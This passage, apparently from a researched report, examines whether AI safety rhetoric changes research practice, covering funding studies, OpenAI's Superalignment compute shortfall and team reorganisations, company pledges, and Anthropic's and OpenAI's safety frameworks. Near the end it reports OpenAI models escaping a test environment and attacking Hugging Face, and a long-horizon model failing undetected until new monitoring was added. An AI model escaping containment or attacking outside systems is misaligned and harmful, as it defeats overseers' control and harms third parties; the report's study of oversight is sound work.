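Relative to this benchmark, American stem cell research was 51% lower in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. Research at the 25 leading American universities was about 33% lower on average, compared with 46% elsewhere, and it recovered almost completely after 2003. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004, raised about $50 million for it from donors by 2006, and kept this work physically separate from federally funded research. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but not afterwards.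 Researchers with other sources of money or help could therefore work around the policy.

Clinton's officials had invited applications but made no grants, so Bush's policy provided the first federal funding for this research. American scientists fell behind while federal support was rising from zero, because they had expected more money with fewer conditions. The conditions also had practical effects. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them less useful for developing treatments, and a scientist who used both approved and unapproved lines needed separate laboratories.

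These practical effects cannot explain much of the fall in 2001. Furman and colleagues estimate that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so few of that year's papers could reflect a policy announced in August. They attribute the early decline to uncertainty after the presidential election, and accept that this uncertainty may have discouraged research more than the policy did. But the election was not decided until December 2000, when researchers had begun many of the papers published in early 2001. The 51% fall looks too large and too early for the election to explain all of it.

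The check on earlier trends is also limited, because it covers only three years. American and foreign citations to the stem cell papers were at similar levels from 1998 to 2000 and separated in 2001. The result held when Furman and colleagues used neighbouring papers in the same journals as the comparison group. It was weaker when they compared against research on adult and animal stem cells, with a significant American shortfall appearing only in 2002–03. They had expected this comparison to be unreliable, because scientists who could not easily use human embryonic cells could switch to adult or animal cells.

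Citation counts can mislead as well. If scientists had stopped citing the embryonic stem cell papers to avoid their funders' attention, the count would have fallen without any change in the laboratory. Furman and colleagues mention this limit of their method. A researcher whose government dislikes the word "safety" would have the same motive to drop the word and continue the work.

### The price of a change of topic

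Money can also draw scientists to a subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much it takes. NIH lets most applicants propose almost any biomedical project, but it also issues requests for applications, which reserve money for particular subjects. Myers used a text-matching algorithm to score how closely each request resembled a scientist's earlier publications, then estimated how similarity and money affected the chance that the scientist would apply. The model had to allow for competition, because more money attracts more applicants and reduces each one's chance of winning, which can make scientists seem less interested in money than they are.

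Myers found that moving a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, a measure of the usual spread in how closely new proposals resemble past work, required about four times as much expected funding. In the working paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers put the cost at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The closest next project might be a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. It would take the fourfold increase to get the virologist to work instead on a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

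Myers's lecture slides *The Economics of Science* (2024) express the result as an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning that a 10% rise in expected funding changes similarity by roughly 1%. Closeness to past work matters much more than the amount of money on offer. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity to a request had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The scientists most likely to answer a new funding theme are therefore those who need to change their work least, and they can also relabel it most easily. Even so, scientists who won these grants did change direction, and the slides report that the changes lasted.

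NIH's requests partly originate in political language. Members of Congress regularly ask NIH to study particular diseases without formally setting money aside. Myers cites earlier research by Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat, who found that the diseases Congress mentioned often became subjects of grants awarded through NIH's requests. NIH staff tend to broaden the subject. After the Zika outbreak, Congress asked for work on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a request that covered many other dangerous microbes. Congress's words affect research here through the money reserved for NIH's requests.

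The fourfold figure may not apply to AI. Biomedical laboratories often buy single items of equipment that cost more than $100,000, and their staff have specialised skills. A machine learning researcher who moves from testing models for bias to testing them for hacking may be able to keep the same chips and much of the same code. NIH staff also told Myers that they use requests to fill gaps in subjects that few scientists choose, so the requests may cover unusually unattractive topics. If so, it could take less money to draw researchers to a more appealing theme.

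### Words without money

Both studies measure policies that involved funding as well as words. Bush's announcement determined which experiments could receive federal grants, and every request that Myers analysed came with reserved funding. When rhetoric and funding change together, difference-in-differences estimates their combined effect, and better statistics cannot separate the two. Isolating the effect of rhetoric requires a case in which it changed while funding stayed the same, or in which the same funding was offered with different wording.

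NIH's "program announcements" are close to the first kind of case. They invite research on a subject, usually without reserving money for it. Myers left out the unfunded ones because their formats vary widely and NIH uses many of them for conferences and training. A researcher could still use them to compare scientists whose work was close to an announced subject with scientists equally close to a similar, unannounced one. If the first group moved further towards their subject, words would be the most likely reason, although the scientists might just be hoping that the announcement had made reviewers more sympathetic.

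Prizes offer another approximation, because they publicly praise a subject but give nothing to most people who work on it. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline whose growth on six measures had been statistically indistinguishable in each of the ten years before the prize.

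Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics produced about 40% more papers than the matched ones and attracted 37% more newcomers. Jin and colleagues also examined 2,853 topics with records of NIH funding. Funding for the prizewinning topics was no higher after the prize than before, so extra NIH grants did not explain the growth. Software classified the papers by topic using their text as well as their keywords, which reduces the risk of mistaking relabelled work for growth but does not remove it.

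The study shows that recognition and growth go together, which Jin and colleagues call a statistical relationship. Prize committees consist of experts, who may see that a topic is about to take off before its publication record shows it. Ten years of matching growth cannot rule that out. Topics also grew more when the prize included money, so even this study does not fully separate words from money. Scientists may also give more weight to the judgement of eminent colleagues than to a minister's speech.

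A more convincing test would be an experiment in which a funder offers the same budget under two descriptions. The funder could randomly assign researchers to receive a call for work on either "AI safety" or "AI security". Reviewers who had not seen the wording could then compare the experiments that each group proposed. This would isolate the effect of the words on proposals, but someone would still have to check later whether the researchers did what they had proposed.

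### Asking the researchers

Even a well-designed comparison gives only an average effect, which reveals little about how individual researchers made their choices. Kaltenbrunner (2020), in *Managing budgetary uncertainty, interpreting policy*, looked at how academics integrate European "grand challenges" programmes into their research agendas. Governments use these programmes to encourage work they consider crucial to society but unlikely to come from companies or traditional grants. As the title suggests, researchers have to interpret such a policy while coping with uncertain budgets. A research agenda can last decades and a grant only a few years, so a scientist may need to fit one long project to several funders' themes in turn.

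Researchers who fit a theme to their existing agenda may change only part of their work, which a count of labelled papers would miss. Someone who studies how language models store facts might win a security grant by promising to look for hidden instructions as well. The main project continues, but the grant adds an experiment that the researcher would not otherwise have run. An interviewer can identify such changes by asking what the researcher would have done with the same money and no theme. Old grant applications are better evidence. If a rejected proposal from three years earlier includes the same experiment under another title, the new theme did not inspire it.

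Researchers may also doubt that a programme can achieve what it promises. Meirmans, de Jong and Paul (2025), in *Making transdisciplinary funding more effective*, held focus groups with medical and natural scientists about European schemes that fund large consortia to work on social problems. The scientists generally thought the schemes were overambitious. Applicants who share this doubt have a reason to promise more than they expect to deliver, and a database of funded proposals would record those promises as if they were work done.

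Interviews have their own biases. A scientist has reason to exaggerate a grant's effect when talking to the funder's evaluator, and may play it down to colleagues. People whose projects were cancelled know a great deal about a policy's effects, but they are hard to find once they have left. Observing laboratories directly avoids relying on people's memories, although the nanotechnology studies showed that an observer's questions can alter researchers' decisions.

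### Indicators for AI safety

The public can see much of the rhetoric about AI safety but only part of the research practice. Counts of safety words in the publications of a company such as OpenAI measure its rhetoric, so they cannot also be evidence that its research changed. That evidence has to come from other indicators, which change at different speeds. Managers can advertise a job within weeks of a decision, while the new employee's first paper may take a year or more.

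The indicators are most useful together. Relabelling is an unlikely explanation if an organisation adopts a new theme and then advertises for different skills, gives the new team computing power and publishes different kinds of experiment, but it is more likely if only the grant titles change. Even when the indicators agree, a new AI model could have caused all the changes, so the dates and the comparison group are still needed to identify the cause.

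| Indicator | What it can detect | How it can mislead | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | New money for a topic and the groups that receive it | Funders may count old programmes under a new heading, and a proposal describes planned work | Public agencies and many philanthropic funders publish awards, but rejected applications usually stay private |
| Job advertisements | The skills an organisation wants, often long before any paper appears | Employers may add fashionable words to an unchanged job or never fill it | Employers post them publicly, and web archives keep some old copies |
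| Staff moves | Teams that grow, shrink or close, and people who leave a topic | People also leave for pay or personal reasons, and a team can change its name but not its work | Employers have full records, while professional profiles and the affiliations on papers give a partial picture |
| Computing power | Whether a team can run large experiments and how much priority managers give it | Some safety research needs few chips, and safety and product teams may share the same experiments | Companies and their cloud suppliers, which rarely publish the division between teams |
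| Methods in papers | What researchers did, regardless of the label they used | Papers appear late, companies may withhold results, and the count depends on where readers draw the field's boundary | Anyone can read published papers, but employers hold the unpublished work |

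## OpenAI: more safety language, and what happened to its safety teams

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the words "safe" and "safety" on its website more than ten times as often in 2024 as in 2022. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future AI systems, but ten months later it closed the team at the centre of that research. It has since closed, merged or rearranged several other safety teams. OpenAI says their work continues elsewhere in the company, which can be partly checked against evidence on its staff, computing power and publications.

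### How often OpenAI mentions safety

For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) collected 424 articles from OpenAI's website, dated from December 2015 to July 2025, and a separate set of research publications. They grouped related words, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", into 75 concepts and counted how often each concept appeared each year. They also read the articles that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it. Their counts for the website include the following.

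| Year | Safe, safety | Risk | Alignment | Ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 24 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| 2022 | 64 | 45 | 57 | 0 |
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 37 | 1 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 40 | 7 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 18 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8%) mentioned ethics, and 11 of those did so once. The article that used the word most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber included the word. A larger share of OpenAI's research publications, 17.2%, mentioned ethics. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*, the company's only dedicated ethicist was reportedly Chloé Bakalar, who left in August 2026 after less than a year.

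Wilfley and colleagues did not adjust the yearly totals for how much OpenAI published, so some of the rise may only mean that the company was writing more. That cannot be the whole explanation, because mentions of "alignment" fell over the same period. "Safety" appeared on the website about as often as "alignment" in 2022 and 17 times as often in 2024. The 2025 figure covers about seven months. At that pace the full year would have reached roughly 550 mentions, so the rise may already have ended.

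Counting words also mixes different meanings. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the rule a program uses to choose its actions. It came to refer to company or government policy only later. In May 2024, just after closing its best-known safety team, OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee. Some of that year's mentions of "safety" came from the committee's name, so closing the team may have added to the count.

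OpenAI's safety language also moved in both directions. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a vocabulary of safety and risk, and that this affected which staff and problems the company valued. The counts support the first claim. The second is about research practice, which Wilfley and colleagues did not examine. They recommend that later studies compare the company's statements with its technical work.

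### The promise of a fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made its most specific safety promise in *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023). It said that AI systems much smarter than people might arrive within the decade and could cause human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control them. A new Superalignment team would try to solve the problem in four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

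The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to apply it to that research. The researchers would first train models with the help of other AI systems, which would assess work too difficult for people to judge. They would then search the models for bad behaviour and examine their internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods could detect them.

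The new team was partly the previous alignment team renamed. Leike said most of that team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). But OpenAI also brought in researchers from other teams, advertised for more, and promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

That wording was ambiguous. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team who said nobody had explained how to calculate the amount. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the computing power for work on the problem, and expected "many teams" to contribute, so the Superalignment team was not necessarily entitled to all of it.

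The phrase "secured to date" mattered too, because it tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company whose computing power doubles every six months. If OpenAI had grown at that rate, 20% of its July 2023 computing power would have been 5% of its total a year later and less than 0.1% after four years. A promise of 20% of all future computing power would have been far more expensive.

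The team reportedly received much less than even the modest readings suggest. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 amount. It had a share of the ordinary computing budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. The team could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely refused. Tech Brew, summarising a *New Yorker* investigation from April 2026, puts the share at about 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

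A share of 1–2% would be consistent with the most lenient reading of the promise, which let OpenAI provide most of the computing power in the fourth year. But OpenAI closed the team in the first year, so any large allocation in the fourth year could only have gone to other people.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have resented how the company had treated the team. But they also had reason to keep quiet, since former employees risked losing their shares if they criticised the company. Leike said publicly that the team was sometimes "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. The shortfall is therefore well supported, although the exact percentage is less certain. It is unclear whether managers treated the team worse than others, because chips were scarce and there are no figures for how often managers refused other teams' requests.

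The sources disagreed about when the team began having trouble getting computing power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour, then reinstated him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever did not return to work. Five sources said computing power became harder to get after this, because the team had lost the one person with enough influence to argue for it. Another said the problem had been there from the start. If the five are right, an internal power struggle explains part of the shortfall, and OpenAI may have meant to keep its promise when it made it.

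### What the team produced and where its members went

The team's best-known result was a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one. The experiment was an analogy for a future in which people would have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. One of Kahn's sources said a lack of computing power had prevented more ambitious projects.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They described an approach that relied much more on testing models under development and less on theories about how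 to control future ones.

The moves within OpenAI preserved some of the research. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at the company until April 2024, said some former members were working on similar projects in other teams. But he also estimated that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI, and that only about 16 were left by August. OpenAI's web article about the supervision experiment credited eight authors, and at least four had left by then: Leike, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jan Hendrik Kirchner.

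Kokotajlo was a critic of OpenAI and made his estimate from outside the company. The estimate covers more than the Superalignment team but excludes staff who worked on the safety of existing products. It also lacks a comparison with the rate at which other researchers left OpenAI that year. Still, nearly half the group is a large loss in several months, and the named departures give the estimate some support.

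Some of the research continued elsewhere. Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence. A fall in safety research at OpenAI would therefore overstate the fall in the field as a whole.

A 2024 Lawfare commentary rejected the harmless explanation that the team closed because its work had become unnecessary. In that case, it argued, Sutskever and Leike could have taken equally well-paid jobs elsewhere in OpenAI. The argument is reasonable for Leike, who gave the treatment of safety as a reason for leaving, but weaker for Sutskever, whose vote against Altman would have made it difficult to stay in any job.

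### From separate teams to one executive

OpenAI reorganised its safety work several more times. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the company disbanded its "AGI readiness" team in October 2024, as senior adviser Miles Brundage resigned. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) reported that part of the team's work went to the company's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go.

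In 2025 the head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, moved to a team working on healthcare. The preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Obsolete reported that OpenAI had meanwhile put all safety governance under a committee called the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI next closed its mission alignment team, which Altman had announced in September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become "chief futurist". A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, that the staff were doing similar work in their new jobs and that such changes were routine in a fast-moving company, but could not say exactly where they had gone.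 The team's purpose was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity, so its closure is weaker evidence about technical safety research than the end of Superalignment is.

The largest change came in July 2026, when OpenAI put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the decision in a memo to staff that Maxwell Zeff of *WIRED* obtained. He wrote that the company was training and releasing models much faster, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He added in a statement that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

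Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left after the reorganisation. His work had included model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Achiam also left, five months after becoming chief futurist, as did Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams.

In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improving AI systems all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

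The two accounts differ less than the denial suggests. Both describe separate people handling separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, now works only on self-improving AI. The remaining dispute is whether people who still report to one executive, but no longer have their own head of preparedness, are a team. That matters if somebody has to compare a model's risks across subjects and advise against releasing it, but an organisation chart cannot show whether Jain has the time and authority to do so.

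### Whether the safety work stopped or spread

The promise of computing power is best described as a decoupling of policy from practice. OpenAI announced a number, but managers kept allocating chips through the ordinary budget. The announcement still helped create a team that included new recruits and published research. It also gave Leike and journalists a figure to judge the company against, which a general statement about caring for safety would not have done.

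OpenAI's explanation deserves more weight for the later reorganisations. A separate safety team may find a problem only after other researchers have finished a model and executives have chosen a launch date. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training the model can change it earlier. The Next Web adds that warnings can pile up in a central risk team without anyone acting on them. Holmes took a similar possibility seriously in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* in 2024, but agreed that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

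However, researchers who report to the person responsible for building better models may find it harder to delay one. In 2026, Google did the opposite and moved its responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. By Chen's reasoning, that team should have lost influence over new models, although it may have gained independence from the people who build them. This contrast is a reason not to treat either arrangement as a measure of how much a company values safety.

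OpenAI continued to do safety research. In December 2024, seven months after the Superalignment team closed, its researchers published a paper on "deliberative alignment", a method of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which appeared ten days after news of the July merger, describes a model designed for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways existing tests had not caught. Staff paused access, built new tests and a system for monitoring the model's longer sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

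This is better evidence than a count of safety words, because OpenAI accepted a delay in using the model and describes what its staff changed. But the company chose what to publish, and the article appeared too soon after the merger to show the effect of the new structure, since most of the work it describes probably began under the old one.

In early August, OpenAI also slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level it classed as critical under its safety framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported the pause together with new security measures. These came after OpenAI's own models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack is a more likely cause of the new measures than either the company's safety language or its reorganisation.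 However, the pause shows that OpenAI could still hold back a model after rearranging its preparedness staff.

The subject of OpenAI's safety research has changed more clearly than its quantity. Superalignment was meant to prepare for systems much smarter than people, while the later publications deal mainly with models that OpenAI is using or about to release. When the *New Yorker* asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He and Brockman had announced the move towards testing current models in May 2024, so in this case the company's words and its research changed together. Whether this counts as a cut in safety research depends partly on how likely methods developed for today's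 models are to work on much more capable ones.

Commercial pressure may also explain the changes in 2026. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. The company also closed Sora, its video app. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer left in the same week that several safety and ethics departures became public. One source described the wider changes as an overdue removal of weak leaders. Departures of safety staff alone therefore cannot show that OpenAI was turning against safety. One would also need to know whether safety staff left at a higher rate than comparable staff in other teams. Kokotajlo's figures suggest that they did in 2024 but do not establish it.

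Data on computing power would help more, but companies have released very little. In Gan's model, an AI company devotes 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The 5% is an assumption about a future company, taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so it can't be used to estimate OpenAI's share. Gan also cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than paying customers, but that figure doesn't separate safety research from work on more capable models.

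Gan's simulations suggest that a company could promise a constant share of its resources to safety before knowing which methods will work, and lose little by doing so. The exception is when safety research also makes models more capable, which is common enough to complicate any such promise. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. When OpenAI had a separate Superalignment team, managers could at least count the chips the team used. With safety researchers inside the teams that build the models, someone would first have to decide which experiments were safety research.

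## Company pledges and safety frameworks: which ones changed what was done

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling future systems. That month, it and six other AI companies also made eight safety pledges to the White House. One pledge included "advancing AI safety research" but set no amount or deadline. That September, Anthropic published a policy with a more precise promise, to stop developing a model if it could not first put adequate safeguards in place. Outsiders can check a precise promise more easily than a vague one, but a company also has more reason to rewrite a precise promise that it finds inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. That August, OpenAI was rewriting its own framework while holding back a model under the existing one.

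### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept the eight pledges. Eight more companies had signed in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024, bringing the total to 16. The pledges ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to marking AI-generated content. One concerned protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

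The researchers split the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. For example, the indicators for the pledge on risks to society were whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described.

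The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. At least one company earned full marks on six of the eight types of pledge, but the average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it.

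These scores may understate what companies did. Only the pledge on public reporting required them to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights. Some signatories also develop few models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems, which make the 17% score weak evidence of poor security.

The scores may also be too generous. The study excluded press reports and leaks, so companies could influence their results by choosing what to publish. OpenAI ranked first, although the scores cover the year it closed its Superalignment team, after reportedly giving it far less computing power than promised. A company that halves its safety research can still earn the point on a yes-or-no indicator for whether it does any.

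The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so a company that was already testing its models would earn the same points as one that started because of the pledge. The researchers recommend that companies report what they did differently because of the pledges. Without that information, the study measures how much companies disclose about the subjects of the pledges but can't show that the pledges had any effect.

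### How a written threshold creates work

A safety framework is more likely to change research than a general promise to be responsible, because it ties an action to a condition. Suppose a company writes that any model able to help an amateur make a biological weapon must have stronger protection against misuse. Someone has to decide how much help is too much. Biologists have to design a test, and engineers have to run it on each new model. If a model crosses the threshold, other engineers have to build the protection, which may delay the launch. All this takes staff and money, so it leaves evidence that a general promise does not.

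A safety framework can fail because its threshold is too vague to test, or because the result arrives too close to a launch for anyone to want to stop it. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned the chief executive, Dario Amodei, in mid-February 2025 that without the right safeguards, a new model might help people create biological weapons. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was days from release, and competitors were rushing to release their own.

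Most frameworks leave a lot of room for such failures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria were demanding, since even a company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would score only 54%. But that would be three times the median, so companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another.

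The weaknesses were often in the parts that should require action. Companies used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions about pausing development, and often did not make clear who would make the final decision. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

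The researchers assessed documents and accept that a company may do more or less than it has written down. Their results are therefore better evidence of what outsiders can hold companies to than of how much safety work companies do.

A California law, SB 53, now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could make managers take pledges more seriously, but it also gives company lawyers a reason to remove commitments specific enough to be violated.

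### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published on 19 September 2023, was an early safety framework and became a template for others. It set out "AI Safety Levels", which are sets of safeguards for models with increasingly dangerous abilities. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail and left the fourth and above largely undefined. The company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Anthropic also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

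Anthropic (2026) wrote in a review of the policy that it had hoped the policy would create an "internal forcing function", meaning that staff would treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. The best evidence that this happened is the third safety level, which Anthropic activated in May 2025. To meet it, staff built and ran classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

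It is hard to know what Anthropic would have done without the policy. The account is the company's own, and its engineers might have built similar filters anyway as models became more capable in biology. Anthropic counts the introduction of such filters by some other companies as a sign of its influence, but those companies may have been responding to the same improvement in their own models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which is better evidence of imitation. Many of the later frameworks followed a 2024 summit in Seoul where governments obtained safety commitments from companies, so Anthropic's example is a weaker explanation for those.

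Testing whether a model had crossed the threshold proved harder than putting the safeguards in place. Anthropic's models began to pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The threshold therefore changed what people worked on, even though nobody could be certain that a model had crossed it.

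Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it moves the most demanding safeguards into the second group. The company must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets "rather than being hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

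Anthropic gave three reasons for the change: the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and no single company could provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. For the third, it cited the research institute RAND, which had judged security against the most capable states' top-priority operations "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so they were easy to meet, but this would have defeated the purpose.

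One objection is that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before reaching the levels where pausing would have required the most sacrifice, which is where the promise mattered most. The company defended the change by comparing itself with other developers, arguing that if one paused while less careful ones continued, the result might be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Two months before the revision, Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that measure risk relative to their competitors could all lower their standards together.

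There is also a reasonable case for the change. If finding danger would force a company to stop work, its staff are under pressure not to find it. They may report risks more honestly when the consequences are milder, and work harder towards a goal they can reach than towards one that requires help from national security agencies. Outsiders can check this by seeing whether the risk reports contain conclusions that are awkward for the company.

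Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and 8 July 2026, so anyone judging whether the company kept its commitments has to know which version was in force at the time.

### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

When one of its models appeared to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, OpenAI still had a rule about stopping development. The rule is part of the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023. SiliconANGLE summarises the threshold as a model being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. If a model reaches that level, according to the text that Fortune quoted in July 2026, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

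On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Axios reported at the time that the company was slowing development because of this possibility, although it had not found that the model had crossed the line. OpenAI confirmed the slowdown on 18 August. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful results, on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development for safety reasons.

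The pause changed how OpenAI used its staff and computing power. Engineers isolated experiments from the internet and from one another, and moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first. OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring of models during training and testing, which it estimated added about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. The company wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

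It is harder to say how much of this was due to the framework. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That report appeared on 30 July, eight days before OpenAI announced its concern about Astra. OpenAI's own account gives both the breach and the concern about Astra as reasons, but its representatives stressed different ones on the same day. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", while Mia Glaese, who leads research and safety, said everything they were doing was intended "to prevent something like Hugging Face from happening again", according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face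 incident*.

Some of the measures can be linked more closely to the framework. After 7 August, OpenAI began monitoring Astra whenever it used tools, which it had previously required only during training and evaluation. It also applied its strictest security to work involving Astra because of the possible Critical rating. OpenAI says Astra played no part in the attack, so the attack alone would not explain why these rules applied to Astra in particular. Even without a framework, though, a cautious manager might have imposed them on the company's most capable model.

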